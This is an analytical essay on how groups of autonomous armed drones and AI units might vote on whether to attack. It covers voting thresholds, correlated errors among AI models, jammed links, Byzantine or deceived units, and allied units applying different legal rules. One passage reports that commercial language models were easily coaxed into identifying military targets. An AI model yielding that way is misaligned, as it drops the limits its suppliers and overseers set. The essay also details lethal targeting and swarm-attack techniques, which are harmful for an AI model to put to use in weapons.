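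Before anyone votes, the odds of a real target are 1 to 19. A vote to attack is nine times as likely for a real target as for anything else (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so each one multiplies the odds by nine. Each vote to hold divides the odds by nine, cancelling one vote to attack. Three votes to attack give odds of 729 to 19, while two votes to attack and one to hold give 9 to 19, the same as a single vote to attack.

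*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that when voters are equally accurate and independent, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. A 51–50 vote among 101 drones would therefore give a commander no more evidence than a single drone's vote. In the paper's example, 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split.

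The same drones look much less safe when their attacks are counted this way. Under majority rule, the group attacks only 2.8% of non-targets, but 27 of its roughly 75 attacks per 1,000 objects are wrongful. Under unanimity, it makes 37 attacks, one of them wrongful, and misses 14 real targets.

Getting a vote from another drone often helps more than applying a stricter rule to the votes already cast. If three drones split 2–1 in favor of attacking and a fourth independent drone also votes to attack, the chance that the target is real rises from 32% to 81%. If the fourth votes to hold, the chance falls to 5%, the same as before any drone voted.

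The share of detected objects that are real threats varies from place to place. If half of the fast objects flying towards a warship are missiles, a 2–1 vote by equally good sensors that an object is a missile has a 90% chance of being right. A voting threshold that suits a ship's defences could therefore be reckless over a road full of refugees, even with identical software.

O'Leary also considered base rates, and advised using consensus only if an agent's accuracy and the prior probability of the favoured option add up to more than one. The drones fail this test, since 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. But the test is too strict, because O'Leary adjusts each agent's accuracy for the base rate before combining the results, which counts the base rate once for every agent. If it is counted only once, a majority vote to attack is right 65% of the time. That is about twice the figure for a lone drone, but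 few commanders would accept it near a clinic.

### How bad is each mistake?

In 1986 the engineers Chair and Varshney derived the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from several detectors. Their rule requires that the detectors be fixed and that their observations be independent given the truth about the object, according to *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015), which used the rule to combine signs of who is using a phone.

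Let D be the probability that a particular unit votes to attack a real target, and F the probability that it votes to attack a non-target. If correct decisions cost nothing, the group should attack when

Σ ln(D ÷ F) over units voting to attack + Σ ln((1 − D) ÷ (1 − F)) over units voting to hold > ln(odds against a real target) + ln(cost of a wrongful attack ÷ cost of a missed threat)

The left side adds up the evidence from the votes, measured as log-likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The right side is how much evidence the group should require, which goes up when real targets are rare and when a wrongful attack is much worse than a missed threat.

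With the three drones, each vote to attack adds 2.20 and each vote to hold subtracts 2.20. The odds against a real target are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94. If both mistakes are equally bad, the term that weighs them against each other is zero, so the score needed to attack is 2.94. A unanimous vote scores 6.59 and passes, while a 2–1 vote scores 2.20 and fails. So even a commander who thought killing a bystander was no worse than letting a tank escape should require unanimity here, because real targets are rare.

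Unanimity is the best of the three thresholds until a wrongful attack is about 38 times as bad as a missed threat. Beyond that point, even three votes to attack are too little evidence, and the group should hold fire or look again. Majority rule becomes best only if a missed threat is more than twice as bad as a wrongful attack. For the warship, where half the objects are missiles, majority rule is best unless one mistake is more than nine times as bad as the other. Anyone who sets k is in effect judging how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

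Some commanders may refuse to put a number on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an alternative, the Neyman–Pearson rule, which sets a ceiling on false alarms and then detects as many real targets as possible. Suppose the ceiling is 1% of non-targets. Three drones can meet it only if all three must agree to attack, so they miss 27% of real targets. Five drones can meet it by requiring three votes, which leads them to attack 0.9% of non-targets and miss 0.9% of real targets. But with 950 non-targets in the area, a 1% ceiling would still permit nine wrongful attacks.

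Both rules require known error rates, and Chair and Varshney's also requires the base rate. Manufacturers can measure errors on a test range, but the rates may be quite different in smoke or against an enemy who uses camouflage. The base rate could change within an hour if civilians started evacuating along a road.

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that the rule is optimal only for the information that remains in the yes-or-no votes. A drone whose software barely leans towards "truck" sends the same vote as one whose software is nearly certain. Sending a confidence score or an image would preserve the difference, but it takes more bandwidth.

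### When one drone has the better view

Chair and Varshney's rule gives more weight to more accurate units, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) also explains. Suppose the drone that labelled the vehicle an ambulance has a clear view of its side and votes to attack 99% of real targets and 1% of non-targets. Its vote has a weight of 4.60, and the other two have a combined weight of 4.39. Its objection outweighs them, and the chance that the vehicle is a real target drops to 4%, slightly below the initial 5%. Under equal voting with k = 2, the group would have attacked.

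A unit's vote to attack can also carry a different weight from its vote to hold. Suppose a jumpy drone votes to attack 99% of real targets and 30% of everything else. Its vote to attack adds 1.19, but its vote to hold subtracts 4.25, because it rarely votes to hold on a real target. For a cautious drone that votes to attack 70% of real targets and 1% of everything else, a vote to attack adds 4.25 and a vote to hold subtracts 1.19. If only one of them can have a veto, it should be the jumpy one, although a designer might well think of the cautious one first. The cautious drone votes to hold so often, even on real targets, that those votes carry little information.

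Designers who prefer equal votes still have to decide which units may vote. O'Leary reports results by Margolis on mixing strong and weak voters. If the best agents are right 90% of the time, adding a weaker group is sure to help only if its members are right more than about 82% of the time. Less accurate voters can still help if there are enough of them, but this may take impractically many. For example, a group of thirty agents that are right 70% of the time would improve only after adding several hundred agents that are right 51% of the time.

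*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks units by qualities that are easier to measure than error rates. In the paper's example, four self-driving cars approach a junction with a pedestrian, each at a different distance and angle. One car counts as an expert for another if it is at least as well placed in every respect. Two cars are not comparable if one is closer but the other has the better angle.

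They define several rules on this basis. The "most expert" rule counts only the best-placed car's judgment. Under the "n-expert" rule, a car reverses its own judgment only if all n of its chosen experts contradict it. They report that majority voting takes a lot of communication and does not necessarily make the group more reliable. They also report that any gain from collaborating depends heavily on the quality of the group.

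A drone can usually determine its distance and angle to a vehicle, so this kind of ranking would be practical in the air. But lower-ranked units adopt the labels that higher-ranked ones assign. If the best-placed drone mislabels the vehicle, the rest may repeat its mistake, and a commander who sees three matching labels could take them for three separate observations.

### Three votes from one mistake

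Now suppose that all three drones share a single judgment 30% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. They might share a judgment because they run the same software, which misclassifies a tractor's exhaust stack as a gun barrel. The shared judgment has the usual error rates, so each drone is as accurate as before, and testing the drones individually would not reveal the change.

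The probability that the drones vote unanimously to attack a non-target is now 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 3.1%, instead of 0.1%. Out of 1,000 objects, they vote unanimously to attack 39 real targets and 29 non-targets. The chance that a unanimous vote to attack identifies a real target falls from 97% to 57%.

Unanimity also loses most of its advantage over majority rule. Drones attack 5.0% of non-targets under majority rule and 3.1% under unanimity, but they miss 5% of real targets under majority rule and 22% under unanimity. Adding drones does not restore the protection. Ten drones that must agree still attack 3.0% of non-targets, and when they all vote to attack, the chance that the target is real is only 47%. Ten drones judging independently seldom all agree, even about a real tank, so when all ten do agree, it is more often because of the common judgment.

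*Odds Law* (2026) proves that this floor is general. As a group grows, the probability of a wrong majority settles at the probability that some shared cause makes its members more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the votes, which is 0.3 in the drone example. The three drones' votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding more drones could never raise that number above 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed a panel of nine, because majority voting diluted its judgments with redundant votes from weaker judges.

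Nobody has published such figures for armed drones, so the 30% is only an illustration. But other AI systems do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A force that bought the best recognition software from three firms might therefore get less variety than it expected.

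In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always produce that answer.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can be even worse. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time to most of a set of very hard science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

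These studies used text, and their measures don't apply directly to a vote on whether to attack. In a yes-or-no vote, two drones that are both wrong always agree, so the important figure is how often they are wrong about the same object. Research on images comes closer to measuring this. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), AI models marked the positions of objects in pictures, and a second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. Comparison with a different model exposed more errors. In one test, a second run of GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while another model exposed 14.

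Models seem more likely to make the same errors in poor conditions. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on clean and degraded inputs. For each pair of models, it divided the number of examples both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average across pairs rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to between 0.42 and 0.49 on the most degraded. The number of examples that at least ten models got wrong rose from 17 to more than 100. Smoke, darkness and dust might have the same effect on drones. If so, requiring a group of drones to agree would give the least protection against wrongful attacks in the conditions where single drones err most, even if the group had passed its tests on a clear day.

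Other evidence favours voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers built on the same AI model to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Each classifier received different examples and context, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them alone. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the fewest false identifications, as expected from the arithmetic. Drones with identical software could benefit similarly from different viewing angles.

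A buyer can measure how much requiring agreement would help. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a score for a set of object detectors. To calculate it, testers find the share of errors on each image that all the detectors have in common, average this over the test images and subtract the result from one. A high score means that at least one detector usually avoids the others' mistakes, and a veto depends on this. An armed force could run the test on drones before relying on a unanimity rule, ideally with images taken in bad weather.

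### Two simulations of searching munitions

In the early 2000s, two US Air Force captains used simulations to study small, cheap munitions that search an area and attack what they identify as targets. In *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (Gillen, 2001), the munitions could cooperate in attacking a target, but each identified targets on its own. Eight munitions searched about 300 square kilometres for 20 minutes. The area held eight real targets, two vehicles that were not targets, and scattered clutter. A munition that identified a target attacked it and radioed the target's position and type to the others.

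Each of the other munitions then calculated a score to decide whether to join the attack. The score was higher if the munition had spent longer searching, if the target had a higher priority, or if the munition was flying away from the target. It was lower if more munitions were already attacking. The radio reports became less reliable with distance and could not be received beyond a maximum range.

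With the best weights for each situation, cooperation improved the average of four measures of success by 5% to 7%. The number of different targets destroyed rose by at most 4% and fell slightly in one of the four scenarios. Most of the benefit came from hitting the same targets again, which is useful when warheads are weak.

The benefit disappeared as false targets became more common. A munition that mistook a bus for a launcher would summon others to the bus. The others had to identify the target for themselves before attacking, but this check helped less when the software was more error-prone. Gillen suggested letting a munition report a target without attacking it, so that others could also examine it before any attack.

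A year later, Dunkel's *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002) tested this idea, again with eight munitions. It compared three schemes. With no cooperation, each munition could attack only what it had identified itself. With joint attack, any munition could attack a target that another had identified. With joint classification and attack, the same munition or different ones had to pass over an object more than once before any of them could attack it. The software combined the confidence of matching identifications and accepted the identification with the highest total, so this scheme was a weighted vote and did not require unanimity.

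A munition that came across a false target had a 20% chance of mistaking it for a real one. Dunkel multiplied that probability by the number of false targets per square kilometre to get a "false target attack rate". A rate of 0.005 means one false target in every 40 square kilometres, about three times the density of real ones. At the highest rate he tested, 0.02, there were about 13 false targets for every real one, not far from the 19 to 1 ratio in the drone example.

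His first results were disappointing because too many of the cooperating munitions attacked a few targets early in the search. He had tuned them partly on a formula that rewarded hits even on targets that were already dead. He corrected the calculations and retuned the munitions to kill more targets and attack fewer false ones. The new runs covered only the weaker of his two warheads, which destroyed a target half the time. Each cell gives the average numbers of real targets killed and attacks on false targets, in that order.

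| False target attack rate (per km²) | No cooperation | Joint attack | Joint classification and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 0 | 1.93 / 0 | 1.89 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 / 1.28 | 1.49 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 / 2.35 | 1.32 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 0.41 |

Joint classification kept false attacks low at every rate of false targets. When false targets were rare, it killed slightly fewer real targets than munitions working alone, because the extra passes took time away from searching. Above a rate of 0.005, it killed more. At the highest rate, munitions working alone wasted nearly half their number on false targets, while groups that checked first still had munitions left for real ones. Preventing wrongful attacks can therefore help a group with a limited supply of munitions miss fewer real threats. The voting arithmetic above leaves out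 this effect because it treats each object separately.

Joint attack, in which munitions shared targets but not the work of checking them, killed fewer real targets than no cooperation at every rate. Too many munitions went after the same objects, and at the highest rate, tuning produced weights that prevented them from attacking anything.

The differences in kills at the low rates are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1 kill). The reduction in false attacks is much larger and is the stronger finding.

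Dunkel also assumed that every munition received every report, though the reports could be wrong. He acknowledged that this perfect communication made cooperation look better than it would be in combat. Gillen more realistically limited the range of reports, but he assumed that attack announcements always reached the whole group. Neither study therefore shows how joint classification performs when some munitions can't receive messages from the rest. Dunkel's targets also stayed still, so the munitions never had to work out whether two sightings were of the same vehicle.

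Another assumption may matter more. The simulation decided each identification by a random draw that did not depend on the viewing angle, so a mistake on the first look did not make a mistake on the second more likely. With a 20% chance of a mistake each time, two independent looks would both be wrong 4% of the time. If a second look repeated 64% of the first one's errors, the lowest figure in *From Seeing to Reporting*, both would be wrong about 13% of the time. Real munitions would probably do better than that, since a second pass offers a new angle, whereas the AI models were looking at the same picture again. They would still be unlikely to match Dunkel's figures if the false target was a bus that looked like a missile launcher from every side.

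Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with modern recognition software in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026), which simulates networked sensors that track drones but do not attack them. To count as supported, a detection must have at least one strong report and at least two usable ones within five metres of the same point. Moving objects that were not drones met this requirement in 12 of 48 cases. Radio signals that bounced off a flat surface on their way out and back also made a drone appear where there was none. Several working sensors in different places could then report the same false position.

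## Can a group agree when links fail or some units are deceived?

The voting figures so far are for groups in which every vote arrives and no enemy has tampered with any. In combat, jamming can cut links, units can stop working without warning, and an enemy can deceive or take control of some units. The group may then agree on something false, fail to agree, or split into parts that act in opposite ways.

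### Averaging and copying

In repeated averaging, each unit keeps replacing its number with the average of that number and those of the neighbours it can reach. Suppose the three drones at the crossroads start with confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 that the vehicle is a military truck. If each can reach the other two, they all arrive at 0.53 in one round. A long chain of drones needs many rounds, because information travels only one link per round. Averaging takes account of how confident each unit is, which a yes-or-no vote does not. But a single unit that never changes its number gradually pulls all the others' numbers towards its own.

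A common defence is to ignore extreme values. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes an algorithm in which each unit discards up to F numbers above its own and up to F below it, then averages the rest. The sound units still converge with up to F bad ones if the network has enough links of the right kind, though that condition is computationally hard to check. The filter can't distinguish a false value from a correct one reported by the only unit with a clear view. In the crossroads example, with F = 1, the other two drones discard the 0.1 from the drone that labelled the vehicle an ambulance, and the group settles at 0.7. If the rule is to attack above 0.6, the group attacks, whereas it would hold fire under plain averaging.

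Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle* that averaging can also leave small differences between units. Two drones that stop at 0.59 and 0.61 would do opposite things under the same rule.

Other methods are based on insect behavior. A honeybee colony looking for a nest must choose one option from a fixed set, which roboticists call the best-of-n problem. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) counts the decision as made when a large majority of the robots share an opinion. Each robot typically advertises its current option for longer if it has measured that option's quality as higher, so better options gain supporters faster.

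*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for how a robot responds to a neighbour's opinion. The study used mathematical models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small robots choosing between red and blue. Under the simpler rule, a robot copies a random neighbour. Under the honeybee rule, a robot that receives a contrary opinion becomes undecided, then adopts the next opinion it receives.

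Copying was usually more accurate than the honeybee rule when the robots responded only to one another. When even a small share of the updates came from stubborn robots, altered messages or the robots' own stray readings, copying often left the swarm deadlocked. The honeybee rule quickly produced a clear majority, even when the two options were equally good, but the majority sometimes favored the worse option.

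A honeybee colony benefits from a quick, united choice because it needs a nest and a divided swarm may not survive. An armed group can hold fire instead. If the evidence for "truck" and "ambulance" is evenly balanced, the honeybee rule may still produce a firm majority for attacking, and an operator who sees only the majority could mistake it for strong evidence. Deadlock is safer here, as long as the group holds fire by default.

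Consulting more neighbours speeds up a group's decision but can make it less accurate. In *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015) had 100 robots adopt the majority opinion among those nearby. When each robot counted up to 25 opinions, the swarm took about 60 minutes to pass 90% agreement on the better site. With up to five, it took about 70. In their mathematical model, the faster setting was less accurate. The robots moved at about a centimetre per second, so the times are a poor guide to how fast drones would decide, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy should carry over.

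Each robot also has to work out when enough others agree. In *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication* (2026), the standard method needed a majority much larger than the required quorum, because robots kept receiving redundant information. An improved method came closer to the threshold, and robots falsely detected a quorum only in the smaller swarms. Armed drones that detect a quorum late could miss a threat, and if they detect one falsely, they could attack without the required votes.

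### Two ships, one missile

An auction usually settles which unit attacks. Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002) tested one at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*. They simulated four ships defending against 20 ballistic missiles due to land within ten seconds of one another. Each ship could usually engage five at a time, so the group had just enough capacity, and if two ships engaged the same missile, another missile usually went unopposed.

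In the simplest coordinated scheme, each ship defends its own list of places and sends no messages. Two ships may then both fire at the same missile if each predicts that it will land in its own sector. By the same logic, neither fires if each predicts that it will land in the other's sector. No double shots occurred in the simulation, because the planners had divided the places so that tracking errors did not cause confusion. But one ship had nothing to defend while two others had more missiles than they could engage, and five or six missiles typically went unopposed.

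The "first launch" scheme lets any ship fire and then announce it, so that the others stand down. In the auction scheme, the ships share their possible shots before firing, and each runs the same selection procedure on the shared list. It applies eight tests in order, such as whether a ship has enough interceptors. The last test picks the ship with the lowest number, so the procedure always produces a single winner. Coordination takes time, and in the more realistic runs the ships could not change an assignment within about 12 seconds of the planned launch.

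With perfect tracking, the auction worked almost without error. With realistic tracking, the ships no longer had matching views of the sky, and each tracked object had an average of 1.3 track numbers. Objects with multiple track numbers accounted for 96% of the double engagements under first launch and 88% under the auction. The ships followed the same rule but disagreed about how many missiles there were. They stopped every missile in only one of the 400 runs with realistic tracking, and that run used the auction.

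In this simulation, the fault wasted interceptors. It could also cause a wrongful attack if a group of drones listed one vehicle twice, because the label "ambulance" might stay on one entry while a drone bid for the other.

Auctions also need a way to release targets claimed by drones that are later destroyed, because otherwise those targets stay reserved and no other drone attacks them. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), simulated drones claim positions in a formation, and a destroyed drone's claims expire within a fixed time. If two drones claim the same position, they resolve the conflict when they next exchange their tables of claims. The swarm could repair its formation after losing half its members without any signal that they had failed, while methods in which claims never expired did far worse.

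### Eight drones, four and four

Suppose jamming splits a group of eight drones into two halves that cannot communicate. The four drones east of a vehicle vote to attack, and the four to the west vote to hold fire. With a fixed quorum of five votes, neither half may attack. If each half counts only the drones it can reach and requires three votes out of four, the eastern half attacks and the western half holds fire. If the links had worked, the vote would have been 4–4 and the whole group would have held fire.

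The table assumes, as before, that each drone is right 90% of the time and errs independently.

| State of the network and rule | Non-targets attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, five votes of eight | 0.04% | 99.5% |
| Split, five votes of eight, default to hold | 0% | 0% |
| Split, five votes of eight, default to attack | 100% | 100% |
| Split, three votes of four in either half | 0.7% | 99.7% |

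With a fixed quorum, the votes have no effect while the group is split. Even if the drones observe the vehicle perfectly and vote unanimously, the default decides whether they fire. Counting only reachable drones makes the votes matter again, but a wrongful attack becomes about 17 times as likely as in the connected group, because either half can start one. The two halves also reach opposite decisions on about 10% of real targets.

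A better voting rule can't remove this choice. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) explains a result that the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. If a network can split, no system on it can guarantee both consistent answers and an answer to every request. A drone in the eastern half can't tell whether the western half voted to hold, voted to attack, or was destroyed by the enemy. It can act without knowing, or it can wait, perhaps forever. Late messages cause the same problem.

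The silence is hard to handle because its possible causes call for different responses. If the other four drones are gone, the survivors can lower their quorum without risk of contradicting them, though they have fewer observations to go on. If the other four are only jammed, lowering the quorum could let the two halves of the group make opposite decisions. Gilbert and Lynch report that, even if the links eventually recover, a group can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than half of its units have failed. A group of eight can therefore lose three units but not four.

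Designers can reduce the harm from a split by setting different rules for different tasks. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems in which some parts always respond and others always stay consistent. Each side of a split armed group could navigate and search on its own but still need a fixed quorum to attack. Using seven drones instead of eight would also ensure that one side of a two-way split has a majority, though a three-way split might leave no side with one.

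The right default after a lost link depends on the target. Drones lose little by holding fire on a vehicle if they can return later, but a ship that holds fire on an incoming missile may sink. Auterion's default of attacking after a lost link relies on an operator having already chosen the target. In a group that was still deciding what the vehicle was, the same default would mean attacking before any decision had been made, which the law restricts where civilians may be present.

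### False votes

A unit may send a false vote because its camera is broken, because an enemy has deceived its sensors, or because an enemy controls it. The rest of the group often can't tell which. If a threshold rule requires k votes from a group of n units to attack, k − 1 false votes to attack aren't enough to cause an attack on their own. Up to n − k false votes to hold can't block an attack, since k units remain to vote for it.

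| Votes needed, of 7 | False votes to attack absorbed | False votes to hold absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

These limits assume that all the other units vote correctly. If an attack requires four votes, two false votes to attack and two honest mistakes are enough to cause a wrongful attack.

Requiring all seven units to agree gives each one a veto. This rule protects best against an enemy who wants to trick the group into attacking, but it also lets a single bad unit block every attack. That unit may only have a cracked lens, or a dead radio if the group counts silence as a vote to hold. Designers could let several units together override one, as the US Air Force does with its missile crews.

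The counts also assume that each unit votes once. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which five honest robots tried to agree on a direction while three malicious ones each claimed two extra identities, giving the malicious side nine in total. Without a defence, all the robots soon agreed on the malicious direction and crashed. With an earlier defence, the honest robots learned to exclude the malicious identities, but only after they had used an average of 70 malicious messages. In all 35 trials, they ended up heading outside the range of their original directions.

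The new method uses no link until measurements of the radio signal show that it is probably genuine. It accepted no malicious link in any of the 35 trials, but it was slower: the honest robots needed about 21 readings per link to form a connected group, compared with about two under the earlier defence. A radio test can expose one robot posing as three, but it would not expose a genuine drone that has been fooled by a decoy and honestly reports what its software detected.

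False votes do more damage when sound units imitate their neighbours. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) models drones that imitate in this way. When between 5% and 50% of the drones were malicious, the accuracy of a majority vote fell to between 0 and 25%. Imitation reduced the vote to chance even without malicious drones, though the paper attributes this to the way it models imitation. The paper's own method, which corrects for conformity, kept accuracy at 83% or higher. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) explains that standard defences assume sound drones err independently and at a fixed rate, and that imitation breaks both assumptions.

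The insect-inspired methods also reach agreement by copying, so they are poorly suited to counting evidence about a target. It is safer for each drone to commit to its vote before it receives any others. Pacheco and colleagues suggest encrypted votes that the robots reveal only after voting closes.

### Units that send different votes to different neighbours

A lying unit can do more harm by sending different votes to different units. Suppose seven drones need four votes to attack, and the six honest ones are divided three to three. The seventh sends "attack" to some of them and "hold" to the rest. All six follow the rule correctly, but those that received "attack" count four votes and fire, while the others count three and hold.

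Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in which generals around a city must agree on whether to attack, although some may be traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows why three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying.

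They prove that, without signatures, a group can guarantee agreement despite f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven units can therefore tolerate two liars, but tolerating three requires ten. In the basic solution, each unit relays the votes it has received, the others relay those reports, and each unit takes a majority at every stage. A unit that receives no order retreats by default. Seven units guarding against two liars would exchange 156 messages to share one vote reliably, and 1,092 to share all seven. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that units can detect a missing one. Neither assumption is safe under jamming.

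Unforgeable signatures remove the limit on the number of liars, because no unit can alter a vote while relaying it. The four-vote threshold then determines how many false votes the seven drones can tolerate, which is three of either kind. However, a captured drone can still validly sign a false vote.

Byzantine agreement guarantees that the honest units act alike, but not that their answer is true. Lamport and colleagues do not try to define a bad plan, and they remark that when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, neither choice could be called bad. That may hold for a choice of strategy, but whether a vehicle is an ambulance is a matter of fact. If a decoy deceives five of the seven drones, the protocol will make all seven adopt the wrong answer.

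Lighter methods are common in practice. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) notes that stronger protocols often need more bandwidth than low-power drone networks can spare, and uses a simple vote to filter out false detections.

Pacheco and colleagues ran the fullest hardware test of a stronger protocol. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a marked landmark while up to four of them lied, stayed silent, did both, or physically blocked the others' view. The robots waited for reports carrying two-thirds of the total voting weight and then followed the majority. A higher threshold would let a silent minority of less than a third block every decision, and a lower one would let a lying minority of that size supply most of the votes needed.

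In 200 trials, the robots never agreed on a false answer. One or two attackers lengthened the process by less than half, but three or four lengthened it much more. In longer simulations, four attackers gained control in 5 of 400 runs. The robots carried no weapons and typically had minutes to decide, so the experiment is better evidence for the protocol's logic than for its use in a fast engagement.

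Their system also moves voting weight from robots that contradict the majority to those that agree with it. This usually weakened the attackers, and the average time to agree fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes after about five decisions. At the crossroads, though, the drone that correctly identified the ambulance would lose voting weight after being outvoted.

Expelling suspects carries a similar risk. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that estimated how much of a floor was white and removed any member that appeared on at least half of the submitted lists of suspects. Newcomers had to contribute valid readings before they could vote. Requiring ten readings instead of one reduced the number of honest robots expelled, but not to zero. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot could report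 a very different number from the rest because it was looking at a different part of the floor.

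## What if the units differ over rules or values?

Suppose the three drones at the crossroads agree on every fact. The vehicle is a military truck beside a clinic, and a strike would probably kill four civilians. The drones come from three allied armies. For a target like this, one army accepts up to ten civilian deaths, another up to five and the third only two. Two drones therefore vote to attack and one votes to hold. A lower pass over the truck would confirm the count without changing any votes.

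Armies can also differ over the law, as NATO and the United States do over a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post. Engineers can create a similar dispute by giving units' software different priorities. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes five versions of a simulated rescue vehicle that share the same planning software. The user orders the vehicle to rescue John, and on the way it comes within reach of Sheila, who also needs rescue. One version maximizes a score that adds 100 points for each person rescued and subtracts 100 for each death, with smaller deductions for time and danger. It diverts to Sheila and arrives too late for John. Another accepts a detour only if it can still save John, so it drives on to him and afterwards picks up a third person. The vehicle is unarmed, but an armed drone could face a similar choice between its assigned target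 and soldiers who need help nearby.

Language models can differ over rules or values because of their training and their suppliers' policies. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI removed some restrictions from the models they supplied to the Pentagon, while OpenAI kept its standard ones. When researchers at Vals AI asked commercial models to identify military targets, about half did so immediately, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). A group that mixed these models could be divided before it considered any particular target.

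### Voting on the findings or on the action

Now suppose the vehicle is a civilian tanker that delivers fuel to an army. An attack requires finding both that the tanker is a military target and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The three units apply different rules and vote as follows.

| Unit | Military target? | Harm not excessive? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
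| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group attacks if it votes on the findings, because each wins 2–1, but holds fire if it votes on the action, because only A favours attacking. Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant breached it, although only one judge accepts both findings. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) treats this as a general problem for groups and calls it the discursive dilemma.

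If an attack requires three findings, the group can attack even when every unit favours holding fire. Suppose the tanker must also be inside the area where the orders allow force. If A rejects only the location, B only the level of harm and C only the military status, each unit favours holding fire, but every finding passes 2–1 and the group attacks.

Under majority rule, voting on the findings never prevents an attack that voting on the action would allow. If two of three units favour attacking, the same two accept every finding, so both methods lead to an attack. If each unit independently has a 90% chance of being right about each finding, the group attacks 94.5% of the targets that meet both conditions when it votes on the findings, and 90.5% when it votes on the action. For military targets where the harm would be excessive, it attacks 2.7% and 2.3% respectively. This calculation assumes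 that there is a correct answer about what is excessive, which the three armies would dispute.

Designers may choose to vote on the findings without realizing it, by writing software that merges the drones' labels into one label and their harm assessments into one assessment, then applies the rules once. Higher voting thresholds reduce the difference between the two methods. If two findings each need six votes from seven units and both pass, at most two units object to either finding, so at least five favour attacking. With unanimity on every finding, the two methods always give the same answer.

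Voting on the findings also gives allies a reason to misreport. If B's army wants to prevent the attack, its engineers can program B to report that the tanker is not a military target, even though it is one under B's rules. That finding then fails 2–1 and the group holds fire. B's army would gain nothing by this in a vote on the action, because B would vote to hold fire anyway.

### No rule avoids the problem entirely

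List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They require a rule for combining judgments to work for any combination of rational judgments by the members, treat all members alike and treat all propositions alike. They also require the group's judgments to be rational, which means that for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation but not both, and that the group accepts whatever follows logically from its other judgments.

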